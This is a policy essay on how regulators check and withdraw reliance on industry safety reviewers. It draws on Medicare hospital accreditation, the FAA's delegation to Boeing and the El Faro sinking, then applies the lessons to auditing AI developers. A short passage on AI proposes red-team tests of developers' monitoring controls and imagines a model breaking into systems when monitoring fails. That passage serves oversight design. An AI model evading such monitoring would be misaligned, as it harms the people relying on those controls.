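Once a standard is precise enough for two inspectors to reach the same verdict, a regulator can find out how often the industry's reviewers are wrong. The regulator can choose from five kinds of check.

| Check | What the regulator does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the reviewers | Sends observers along on an industry review | Careless methods, such as taking a manager's word without proof | Faults that reviewers and observers both overlook, and how reviewers behave when nobody is watching |
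| Repeating a review | Inspects the same firm again within weeks, without seeing the first report | Serious faults that the industry missed, and how often it misses them | Faults that the firm fixed in between |
| Unannounced random visits | Picks firms by lot and arrives without warning | How firms work on an ordinary day | Faults that a short visit doesn't reach |
| Visits after complaints | Follows up reports from staff, customers or the public | Harm that people have seen for themselves | Anything that nobody notices or dares to report |
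| Direct tests of results | Measures the outcome, such as deaths, emissions or a model's answers | Whether firms are safe in practice, whatever their paperwork says | Disasters too rare to show up in the figures |

The NRC mainly watches INPO's accrediting board, while the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. There is some evidence from US hospitals on most of these checks, including published figures on how often private accreditors missed serious problems.

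### How Medicare relies on accreditors

Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can either have state inspectors survey it or get accreditation from a private body approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. CMS then deems accredited hospitals compliant. In 2021, 82 per cent of Medicare's hospitals were accredited, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission, the largest of four hospital accreditors, accredited 2,922 of them.

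Hospitals choose their accreditor and pay its fees, so their experience is better evidence about hired auditors than about a consortium such as INPO.

CMS used to check the accreditors by repeating a sample of their surveys. State inspectors carried out a full survey of each sampled hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's survey, without knowing what the accreditor had found. If they found a serious deficiency, the hospital lost its deemed status and came under state supervision until it had fixed the problem. A deficiency is serious if it substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care or endangers patients. In the year to September 2019 the states repeated surveys at 99 hospitals, about 3 per cent of those with deemed status.

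CMS reports the result as a disparity rate, the share of repeat surveys in which the state found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed. For hospitals, the rate was 42 per cent in the year to September 2019 and 45 per cent over the next five months. CMS then suspended the surveys because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so these are still the latest published rates.

### Why the disparity rate misleads

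Suppose a regulator repeats 100 surveys and finds 40 deficient hospitals, 35 of which the accreditor had passed (these numbers are invented). The disparity rate is 35 out of 100, or 35 per cent. The accreditor caught only five of the 40 deficient hospitals, so its miss rate is 35 out of 40, or 87.5 per cent. The disparity rate therefore understates how often the accreditor misses a deficient hospital.

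The disparity rate looks better because its denominator includes the 60 hospitals that had no serious deficiency. An accreditor that passed all 100 hospitals without visiting any would have a disparity rate of 40 per cent, only slightly worse than 35 per cent.

The real figures show the same problem. The table gives CMS's results for the year to September 2019, with miss rates calculated from them.

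| Type of provider | Repeat surveys | Seriously deficient | Accreditor missed a serious deficiency | Disparity rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 87.5% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88.5% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 87.5% |

The disparity rate for accreditors of home health agencies was about one-fifth of the rate for hospital accreditors, but their miss rates were identical. Medicare's building rules, which hospitals often break, don't apply to home health agencies because they treat patients at home. Their accreditors therefore had fewer deficiencies to miss. Psychiatric hospitals had the highest disparity rate in the table and the lowest miss rate.

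A miss rate is unreliable when it is based on only a few deficient firms. With 42 misses among 48 deficient hospitals, the true rate probably lies between about 75 and 95 per cent, but with seven misses among eight deficient home health agencies, it could be anywhere from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent. A regulator should therefore publish the counts along with both rates.

The hospital figure also needs some caution. CMS counts a survey as a miss if the accreditor overlooked even one serious deficiency, although it may have caught others at the same hospital. Fire safety, for which CMS also counts individual findings, gives a milder picture. In 2019 and early 2020 state inspectors cited hospitals' sprinklers 165 times, and accreditors had missed 53 of these problems, or about a third. (CMS reports this as a disparity rate of 5.5 per cent, because it divides the 53 misses by all 960 fire-safety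 citations.)

Some of the missed problems may also have arisen in the 60 days between the two surveys, and state inspectors can be wrong. But hospital accreditors most often missed problems with the physical environment, and a hospital is unlikely to have lost a fire barrier in two months. CMS also gives accreditors credit for noting a comparable problem even if they rated it less serious, which works in their favour.

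A small sample makes the disparity rate less certain, and the estimate can be too high or too low. CMS is mistaken to warn that small samples can raise the rate. It compares 12 misses in 77 surveys with 12 misses in 38, but a regulator that halves its sample should expect to find about half as many misses.

In 2004 GAO, the investigative agency that examined the NRC's failure at Davis-Besse, recommended that CMS use its sample to estimate the performance of all hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. CMS replied that the sample was too small and that it could not afford a larger one.

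Until 2020 CMS also scored accreditors on tasks such as notifying facilities of survey results on time. Accreditors averaged between 94 and 97 per cent on that measure. CMS dropped these scores because they measured administration rather than the quality of the surveys.

### Watching surveyors instead of repeating surveys

In 2018 CMS began testing a different method, in which state inspectors watched the accreditors' surveyors at work. Unlike a repeat survey, this could show why surveyors missed problems, not just that they had. The first 30 visits revealed several habits that could explain the misses, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). Some surveyors kept to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some used yes-or-no checklists that could miss subtle hospital-wide faults. Some may have accepted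 what staff told them without checking records or looking for themselves.

In February 2024 CMS proposed to use both repeat surveys and observation, and to compare the results to see whether an accreditor needed better methods, better findings or both. But the final rule, published on 16 June 2026, keeps only the observation. It takes effect on 16 June 2027.

CMS had practical reasons. Hospitals disliked going through two full surveys within 60 days, and commenters said there were too few government inspectors for the work. Accreditors objected that a hospital could change between the surveys. They also preferred being observed, but their preference is a weak reason to choose a method of checking them.

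The new measure is called the process disparity rate. If an accreditor should have examined 100 Medicare conditions and observers saw it examine 75, the rate is 25 per cent. The rate measures only whether surveyors examined the conditions, so an accreditor could get a perfect score and still overlook serious deficiencies.

Observed surveys may also differ from ordinary ones. In the pilot, CMS had to tell accreditors which surveys it would observe so that both teams could arrive together. It had worried that accreditors would send their best people, but it rarely saw the same surveyors twice. That eases the worry, but the surveyors may still have worked more carefully than usual. The final rule requires observers to come unannounced, though CMS says it may have to be flexible because survey dates often change at short notice.

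Surveyors appear to affect how hospital staff work, so government observers can probably affect how surveyors work. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during a Joint Commission survey with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. Death rates were slightly lower among those admitted during the survey.

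The 2024 proposal was the better plan, because repeat surveys measure how much accreditors miss and observation helps explain why. CMS could have reduced the burden by repeating only part of a survey, such as the fire-safety checks. Doing so within a few days would also have left the hospital less time to change. CMS can still order another survey after an observation reveals problems, and it still investigates complaints, but neither provides a random sample for calculating a miss rate.

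The same rule deals with conflicts of interest. Some accreditors sold consulting to the hospitals they accredited, including mock surveys that rehearsed the real one. The 2024 proposal would have banned paid consulting before a hospital's first survey, in the 12 months before a later one, and in response to a complaint. According to CMS (2026), the final rule bans mock surveys before the first survey and in the 12 months before reaccreditation. *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards* (Slater, 2026) reports that the rule also requires accreditors to arrive without notice, because some had warned hospitals in advance. Hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors. GAO reports that CMS expects the whole rule to cost about $2.6 million a year.

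### What complaints reveal

Complaints lead inspectors to different problems from the building defects that accreditors most often missed. According to CMS, inspections prompted by complaints about accredited hospitals found 1,210 serious deficiencies over the three years to September 2021. The most common concerned patients' rights (388), nursing (206) and infection control (144). Patients and their families are more likely to notice that a nurse hasn't come than that a fire barrier has a gap.

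Inspectors still found deficiencies by following up reports in 2021, when no repeat surveys took place. A regulator that relies on an industry programme should therefore have its own way for people to report problems, because reports keep arriving even when it has no money for routine inspections.

A regulator can use each confirmed complaint to check the industry's work. If inspectors find a problem that has probably existed for years, they can look up the last accreditation report and ask the reviewers why it doesn't mention the problem. But the regulator can't use complaints to calculate how often reviewers miss problems, because complaints lead it to firms where trouble is more likely.

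### Whether accredited hospitals have better results

The most direct test of an industry programme is whether people are safer at the firms it approves. Lam (2018), a study in the *BMJ*, compared 4,400 US hospitals using data on more than 4.2 million Medicare patients. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*, by Commins, reports that 3,337 of the hospitals were accredited and state inspectors reviewed the other 1,063. Death rates were the same in both groups, and accredited hospitals had only slightly fewer readmissions, according to Crist of Reuters Health. Patients did no better at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission than at those with another accreditor.

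The study compared accredited hospitals with hospitals that the government inspected, not with hospitals that nobody inspected, so it does not show that accreditation failed, though many people read it that way. A regulator that wants to replace its own inspections with an industry programme needs the two to work equally well. The result is consistent with that, but also with neither having much effect. Hospitals were also not assigned to a route at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

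In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) objects that accreditation does not improve every aspect of care, so researchers should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. The objection is fair because a hospital's death rate depends heavily on how ill its patients are, and better fire barriers affect it only if there is a fire.

Other research is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review of studies from several countries, found 24 that looked at patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five reported no benefit, and none found overall harm. However, some of the studies that found lower death rates compared hospitals that complied well with accreditation standards with those that complied poorly. These studies suggest that the standards identify better hospitals, but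 not that accreditation improved them.

*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 1,043 large hospitals accredited by either the Joint Commission or its competitor DNV. Only one of 24 outcomes differed significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance. The two accreditors might be equally good or equally poor. A regulator could not tell which from patients' outcomes alone, so it would still need to repeat some of the accreditors' inspections.

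### Random inspections in California

Inspections can also make workplaces safer, apart from what they reveal about an industry's reviewers. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected.

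Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The plausible ranges are wide, at 2 to 18 per cent for injuries and 8 to 51 per cent for their cost. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the improvement seemed to last at least five years. He put the savings in medical costs and lost earnings at very roughly $230,000 per inspection.

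The researchers took their injury figures from insurance claims instead of firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so logged injuries can rise after an inspection even when actual injuries don't. An AI regulator would face the same problem, because a developer that improves its monitoring after an inspection will probably report more incidents. To tell better reporting from worse safety, the regulator would need a source that the inspection doesn't affect, such as reports from companies whose systems an AI agent had entered.

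The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or drove firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 per cent of the others. The evidence on sales is weaker, since the data could not rule out a fall of about 8 per cent.

Although the agency chose firms at random, the study was not a full randomised experiment. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw but not chosen, so they selected comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. The Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate, but accepts that inspections caused at least part of the improvement because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

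A regulator that cuts its own inspections may therefore reduce safety even if the industry's reviewers miss nothing. Visits by private reviewers might have a similar effect, but the California inspectors worked for a government agency that could punish violations. The study covered only firms with a single site and at least ten employees, so the size of the effect may differ for AI developers.

Levine also warned Congress about judging a voluntary programme by its members' accident records. The federal workplace safety agency reports that firms in its Voluntary Protection Programs have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. But a firm must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods, which in this example have no effect. Two years later some have fewer injuries by luck, and only those may join,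 so the programme appears to have made its members safer. If SAFA admitted only developers with few incidents, its members could look safer for the same reason.

### How many reviews to repeat

A regulator can calculate how many reviews it must repeat to have a good chance of catching a miss. Let *p* be the share of all industry reviews that missed a serious fault, and *n* the number that the regulator repeats, chosen at random. Each repeat has a chance of 1 − *p* of finding no missed fault. The chance that all *n* find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one is:

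1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one review that missed a fault, the regulator needs to repeat 29 reviews if 10 per cent of them missed one, 59 if 5 per cent did, and 299 if 1 per cent did. At the 42 per cent disparity rate that CMS found in hospitals, six would be enough.

In this formula *p* corresponds to the disparity rate, so it can be low either because the reviewers are good or because few firms are deficient. If 5 per cent of firms are deficient and the reviewers miss all of them, *p* is only 5 per cent.

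The formula also helps to interpret a clean result. If the regulator repeats 29 reviews and finds no missed faults, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 10 per cent of reviews missed one. If it repeats only ten and finds none, the share could still be as high as about 26 per cent.

A regulator must repeat more reviews to measure how often reviewers miss faults than to catch a single miss. If it repeats 30 reviews and finds three misses, it would estimate the miss rate, *p*, at 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent.

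The formula assumes a large number of reviews. In a small group, each repeat that finds nothing makes the next more likely to find a missed fault, so the chance of finding one is slightly higher than the formula gives. Suppose four of 40 reviews missed a fault and the regulator repeats ten. The chance that the first repeat finds nothing is 36 in 40, the second 35 in 39, and so on down to 27 in 31. Multiplying these gives a 30 per cent chance of missing all four, and so a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one. The formula would give 65 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the regulator would have to repeat 21 reviews.

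These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- The regulator picks reviews at random, and nobody can predict which ones.
- The fault is still there when the inspector arrives.
- The regulator's inspector never misses a fault or reports one that doesn't exist.
- One missed fault doesn't make another more likely. (The calculation for a small group doesn't need this, because it takes the number of faulty reviews as given.)

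The third assumption, that inspectors catch every fault the industry missed, is the least realistic. If 10 per cent of industry reviews missed a fault and inspectors catch only half of those faults, the regulator needs to repeat 59 reviews instead of 29. A regulator can estimate what share of faults its inspectors catch by sending two of them separately to the same site, or by planting simulated faults.

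### Sampling when there are only a few developers

The White House Accord has only six companies, so a regulator could visit them all and sample the model releases, safety controls and incidents at each.

To check releases, the regulator would start with a list of every model version in use, including those used only inside the company. It would pick some and repeat the auditor's tests for dangerous capabilities. Repeat reviews should work better here than in hospitals, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested. The developer would also have to keep the tools and safeguards used in the test. Because a model's answers to the same question can vary, the regulator should run each test several times before concluding that the auditor was wrong.

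To test controls, the regulator could send simulated attacks through the company's monitoring system and count how many the system catches. It could run some of these tests without warning, using ordinary customer accounts on a public AI service. To find incidents that the company and its auditor overlooked, it could search a random sample of logs. It should also follow up outside reports, such as AISI's warning to OpenAI in August.

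A regulator learns less from 60 checks at six developers than from checks at 60 separate firms. One developer's controls may all depend on the same monitoring software, and the same auditor may have reviewed them all. If one review is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

When a careless auditor may have missed faults in all of a developer's controls, a regulator is more likely to find a fault by spreading its checks across developers. Suppose, for illustration, that auditors missed faults in 10 per cent of controls. If the faults are independent of one another, checking ten controls at one developer gives a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. Now suppose instead that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of having had an auditor who missed faults in all of its controls, and that the other developers have no faults. The same ten checks then give only a 10 per cent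 chance, because the other nine repeat the result of the first. Checking one control at each of six developers gives a 47 per cent chance, or less if several developers share an auditor.

When faults occur together, the first is harder to find than if they were scattered, but finding it makes the others easier to locate. The regulator should therefore spread its first checks across developers, auditors and types of control. If it finds a fault that an auditor missed, it should look for the same fault wherever that auditor has worked and at other developers that use the same software.

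Incidents and releases also overlap. If a new model breaks into a computer system because its monitoring failed, the regulator may count a bad release, a weak control and an incident, even though all three have the same cause. When the regulator estimates how often the auditors go wrong, it should count these as one failure, not as three independent pieces of evidence.

Sampling saves the regulator little work when it checks tests for the most dangerous capabilities. Suppose the six developers release 12 major models in a year, and auditors wrongly pass two of them on a test of whether they help with biological weapons. The regulator would have to repeat nine of the 12 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake, and it might still miss the other. It would do better to repeat all 12 and use random sampling for controls and logs, which are too numerous to check in full.

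## Recognising failure and withdrawing reliance

A regulator that finds serious faults the industry's reviewers missed has to decide when to stop relying on those reviewers. Regulators often decide late. US aviation officials took a power back from Boeing only after two of its aircraft had crashed, and the Coast Guard overhauled its supervision of private ship surveyors only after a cargo ship sank with everyone aboard. Both cases had shown earlier signs of trouble.

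### Six warning signs

| Warning sign | Record in which it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never fail anyone | The programme's list of decisions | No large US accounting firm failed a peer review in 25 years |
| Serious findings stay open | The dates on which reviewers reported each problem and confirmed its repair | US cargo ships sailed for long periods with safety defects |
| Accidents happen at highly rated firms | Accident reports, read beside each firm's last review | The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer while its reactor lid corroded |
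| Reviewers report pressure | Confidential surveys and complaints | Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the government feared for their careers |
| The miss rate rises | The regulator's repeat inspections | Nobody could see such a rise at US hospitals after 2020, when Medicare stopped repeating surveys |
| The regulator can no longer do the work | Its own staffing and training records | The Coast Guard inspector who checked a steamship's machinery had no steam qualification |

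None of these signs proves that a programme has failed. INPO's board almost never withdraws accreditation, for example, but that may be because plants fix their problems. Two signs together are more informative. If reviewers fail nobody while government inspectors keep finding serious faults, good conduct can't explain the firms' clean record.

Accidents at highly rated firms are the last sign that verification is failing. Pressure on reviewers and the loss of government experts can show up years earlier.

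The industry programme keeps the records of its decisions and open findings, so a regulator should make regular access to them a condition of reliance. The regulator should also ask reviewers directly whether they face pressure, because they may not trust a survey run by their employer. The regulator's own loss of skills is harder to uncover because an agency has little reason to disclose it, so an inspector general or a legislature's auditors are better placed to look for it.

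The regulator should also write down in advance how it will respond to each sign. It might promise to double its inspections if any serious finding stays open for more than 90 days. Without such commitments, an agency that doesn't want to take the work back can find an excuse to ignore each sign as it appears.

### How Boeing employees came to act for the government

Congress has let federal aviation officials delegate some of their checks since the 1920s. In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allows a unit inside the company to approve designs, witness tests, inspect aircraft and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. More than 1,000 people work in the unit. They must act independently of Boeing when they do the FAA's work, but Boeing pays them.

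This case involves delegation to a single firm rather than a consortium, so it is weak evidence about peer review like INPO's. It is more relevant to the internal teams that AI companies promised to set up under the White House Accord.

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. For the 737 MAX, the FAA issued the type certificate but left Boeing's unit to approve much of the detailed work behind it. That work included the safety assessment of MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during flight testing, and some FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change.

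In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to ch-aviation, an aviation news service.

A warning sign appeared in 2016, two years before the first crash. When Boeing surveyed the employees who did delegated work, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, according to the House committee that investigated the crashes.

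Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with the unit's members and gave the FAA a say in who joins. It also required the FAA to make manufacturers run a formal safety management system, and to appoint an expert panel to review how companies such as Boeing use their delegated powers.

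### What the expert panel found in 2024

Over a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. It published its conclusions in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

Boeing had separated the unit's management from the design engineers in 2021 and appointed an ombudsperson for the unit's members in 2022. The panel thought these changes left less room for retaliation, but Boeing could still punish a member through pay or by ranking them for furlough. Each year Boeing audited how well the unit's engineers did their FAA work, and the supervisors who controlled their pay took part. Some engineers had a new supervisor on paper but still reported to the old one.

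Boeing employees distrusted the company's anonymous reporting channel and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems. But a manager who decided a team's pay and promotions might also have to investigate its complaints. The panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved the concerns raised with managers. A regulator that counted only formal reports could therefore have mistaken distrust for a lack of problems.

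When the panel asked for figures on whether the reforms were working, Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring the reforms' effect. Boeing may have reduced the pressure on its reviewers, but neither the company nor the FAA could show by how much.

Some of the pressure came through the FAA itself. Interviewees described FAA managers making agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Protecting reviewers from their employer does not help if the regulator's managers side with the employer. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, nine of which it had to carry out alone or with Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

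### Taking back the final certificate

The FAA withdrew parts of Boeing's authorisation but never all of it. In November 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, it took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In February 2022 it did the same for the 787, after production defects such as gaps in the fuselage had repeatedly halted deliveries.

This suited the 787, where the problem lay in how Boeing built and inspected the aircraft. It was less suited to the MAX, because the delegated work that had gone wrong was design approval. MCAS was part of the approved design, so comparing finished aircraft with that design would not have revealed the problem. The FAA did gain leverage, because Boeing couldn't deliver a MAX without an FAA signature.

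FAA officials tried to return the power to Boeing in August 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and that problems with 737 inspections were increasing, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. For the 787, the officials had relied on only three inspections. Even if 30 per cent of aircraft had a serious fault, three perfect inspections would find no serious fault about a third of the time.

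In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing workers had removed the plug for a repair and not put back the bolts that held it. The FAA kept issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates itself and limited production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aerocorner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

The FAA's next attempt had a better design. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient than the FAA's, they should have recorded fewer problems in their weeks. After eight months the agency reported "comparable production quality findings" and restored Boeing's full power to issue certificates from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*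 (Werner, 2026) reports that the agency had also raised the production limit to 47 aircraft a month by then.

This was much stronger evidence than three inspections, but Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and had a strong incentive to be strict while it lasted. The FAA's announcement also contains no counts, so outsiders can't tell how closely the two sets of findings matched.

The trial also needs enough aircraft to detect a difference between inspectors. Suppose FAA inspectors find a serious problem in 10 per cent of aircraft and more lenient company inspectors record such a problem in only 5 per cent. A trial would need about 430 aircraft in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 40 aircraft a month across both groups, that would take nearly two years. A trial comparing minor problems could be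 much shorter because they are more common.

The trial also tested only the inspection of finished aircraft, so it provided no evidence on whether the unit's engineers could now reject a design without harming their careers. The FAA did not extend Boeing's powers over design when it returned the certificates, and Boeing still could not approve the MAX 7 or MAX 10 on its own.

### The sinking of El Faro

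On 1 October 2015 the US cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin while sailing from Florida to Puerto Rico, killing all 33 people aboard. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the head of the Coast Guard, Admiral Paul Zukunft, mainly blamed the captain's decision to sail close to the storm. But he also found that the Coast Guard had failed to supervise the private body that inspected the ship.

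That body was the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society. Classification societies set technical standards for ships and survey them for a fee. Under the Alternate Compliance Program, which began in the 1990s, the Coast Guard accepts their surveys in place of many of its own inspections. ABS classed 92 per cent of the large ocean-going ships under the US flag. This arrangement, like hospital accreditation, is closer to hired auditing than to a consortium.

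The Coast Guard's ability to check the surveyors had declined for years. Its inspectors had once examined ships alongside them, but these joint visits "atrophied over time", according to Marine Link, a shipping news site. In 2012 the Coast Guard abolished the headquarters post that served as the societies' single contact. At about the same time it closed a centre that specialised in older ships like El Faro. It set no minimum number of checks on ships in the programme and no minimum qualification for the inspectors who made them. *Steam Ship El Faro* (2017), the report of the U.S. Coast Guard's investigating board, sets out these failures.

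The cargo ship El Faro was 40 years old and ran on steam. The Coast Guard inspector who examined its machinery had no steam qualification, according to the National Academies' *Strengthening U.S. Coast Guard Oversight and Support of Recognized Organizations* (2021). The ship sank before 2016, when it was due to receive extra attention because the Coast Guard's risk software had flagged it, mainly for its age and type.

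After the sinking, the Coast Guard sent a team of specialist inspectors to other ships in the programme that it considered risky. They found many long-standing safety defects and often banned the ships from sailing. The findings show that surveyors had let some ships sail for long periods in poor condition. They don't show how common such defects were across the fleet, because the inspections targeted risky ships.

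The board found that surveyors were reluctant to delay a commercial ship, particularly over problems outside the survey they were there to do. They also faced no consequences for missing glaring defects. The Coast Guard had no system for linking a poor inspection to the society responsible, so it could not have calculated from its own records how often ABS missed defects.

Better inspections might not have saved El Faro. The wreck lies about 15,400 feet down, and investigators judged the likely condition of its ventilation ducts partly from a sister ship. They thought corrosion had probably made the flooding worse, but could not tell by how much. There is firmer evidence that both ABS and the Coast Guard had failed to make sure that the crew launched and manoeuvred the lifeboats as international rules required.

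### What the Coast Guard changed

Zukunft chose to reform the programme instead of taking the work back. He agreed to publish an annual report on ships' compliance and the societies' performance, and to upgrade the Coast Guard's database. The board wanted each defect to stay open in the database until the society reported the repair in writing. He also promised a procedure for stopping an individual surveyor from working on US ships. The board had recommended civil penalties only against the ship's operator (Konrad, 2017).

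Zukunft accepted that the Coast Guard should watch more of the societies' work, but rejected what he called an arbitrary increase. He wanted to use risk data to decide how often inspectors attended. That uses scarce staff well if the data are sound, but the Coast Guard had just found that its risk software had wrongly counted a death from a heart attack against El Faro. A minimum number of random visits would have guarded against such errors.

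Some of the reforms have lasted. The Coast Guard has published a *Flag State Control Annual Report* for every year from 2017 to 2024. By 2021 it also had a new inspection manual, a yearly workshop on oversight and a course on steam propulsion, according to the National Academies. But it still struggled to keep inspectors long enough to reach the highest qualification level, and it was asking to add about 100 posts to its more than 650.

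### The steps of withdrawal and restoration

The two cases suggest a series of steps that a regulator can take, with different evidence needed to reverse each one.

| Step | What the regulator does | When it fits | Evidence needed to restore reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections | Repeats more reviews and watches more reviewers at work | Warning signs appear but the cause is unclear | A random sample shows a miss rate below a limit set in advance |
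| Conditions | Sets deadlines for repairs, or limits what a firm may do until it makes them | The regulator knows the fault and the firm or reviewers can fix it | The regulator's own tests show that the repairs work |
| Partial recall | Takes back one task, one group of firms or one reviewer's work | The fault affects only part of the programme | Government and industry reviewers get similar results in a trial, and someone has fixed the original cause |
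| Full recall | Stops accepting the programme's findings | Reviewers hide faults, or the programme won't correct them | The programme passes a fresh assessment and gets its work back in stages |

A regulator shouldn't have to take these steps in order. If reviewers have falsified results, more inspections will only confirm that the regulator can't trust them. But if one surveyor has been careless, withdrawing all work from the classification society would penalise many competent people and leave ships waiting. The procedure for stopping a single surveyor lets officials act without disrupting the fleet.

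The FAA both limited production and kept the authority to issue final certificates. Withdrawing reliance entirely is rarer. Congress came close in 2002, when it replaced accounting firms' peer review with a new oversight board.

A regulator also has to take back authority from the people who make the mistakes. If delegated engineers approve a dangerous design, the regulator needs to take back some design decisions, or at least examine late changes itself. Taking back whichever task is easiest may look decisive, but the dangerous task would still be delegated.

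The regulator should publish its criteria for restoring reliance before it collects evidence. Without agreed criteria, officials can settle for whatever evidence they happen to have, as the failed attempt of 2023 shows. The criteria should cover the original cause of the failure as well as the latest results. If reviewers were afraid to report faults, a year of good inspection results is not enough. The regulator also needs to know whether reviewers who reject the company's work still get promoted.

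### Why the threat depends on staff

A regulator's threat to take back safety reviews from an industry programme will worry firms and the programme's reviewers only if they think the regulator could do the work. Suppose the programme employs the equivalent of 60 full-time inspectors and the regulator has ten. If the regulator took back all the reviews, it would complete about two months' worth in a year. Firms would complain about the delays, their customers would complain to legislators, and the regulator would probably have to return the work before anyone had fixed the problem that led it to step in.

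The FAA could take back the issuing of airworthiness certificates because checking finished aircraft was a limited task for which it had inspectors. Taking back design approval would have been far harder. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, historically with fewer than 100 assigned to Boeing, while Boeing employs at least 40,000 engineers. The expert panel also heard that experienced people were leaving the FAA's oversight of Boeing without being replaced.

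Money alone can't quickly restore lost skills. An apprentice Coast Guard inspector spends three years at a large training port and must earn four qualifications before moving to other posts. Military inspectors then generally change posts about every three years. An agency that decided on a full recall could therefore wait years for people qualified to carry it out.

Officials also need the confidence to stop a firm that reviewers have cleared. The El Faro board found that local Coast Guard commanders often lacked the experience to make such decisions quickly. A shortage of replacement ships on some routes made these decisions harder. US law reserves domestic sea routes for American-built ships, so holding one in port can interrupt supplies to a place like Puerto Rico. A regulator should plan for such disruption before it needs to act, because a firm that customers can't do without is hard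 to stop even when the evidence is clear.

The best way for a regulator to keep its skills is to use them. When Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, government inspectors regularly did the same job as the company's. Now that Boeing issues all the routine certificates, the FAA will still inspect production, but its staff will get less practice at the final check. The FAA could have preserved the skill, and kept comparing its results with Boeing's, by doing the checks one week in ten, which would have taken a fifth of the work of alternate weeks.

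### Whether delegation is unavoidable

Defenders of delegation argue that government can no longer do without it. Zukunft wrote in 2017 that private ship inspection had gone "from an option to a necessity". View from the Wing argues that the FAA cannot reproduce Boeing's technical organisation and that the people who understand an aircraft best work for its manufacturer.

They can also point out that government inspectors miss things, as the NRC's did at Davis-Besse. FAA staff had been issuing the certificates for all new MAX aircraft since 2019, including the one that later lost its door plug. The bolts were missing behind the cabin wall, where a final inspection was unlikely to catch the problem.

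This is a strong argument against ending delegation altogether, but a much weaker one against taking back part of the work or paying for enough staff to do so. Delegation also becomes more necessary when an agency lets its own skills decline. After the cargo ship Marine Electric sank in 1983, investigators criticised the private surveys it had undergone, but the Coast Guard's commandant at the time refused to condemn the whole system. Zukunft gave the same answer 34 years later, when the Coast Guard relied far more heavily on private surveyors. Some of that dependence arose because shipping grew and ships became more complex, but the Coast Guard also chose to close a centre of expertise.

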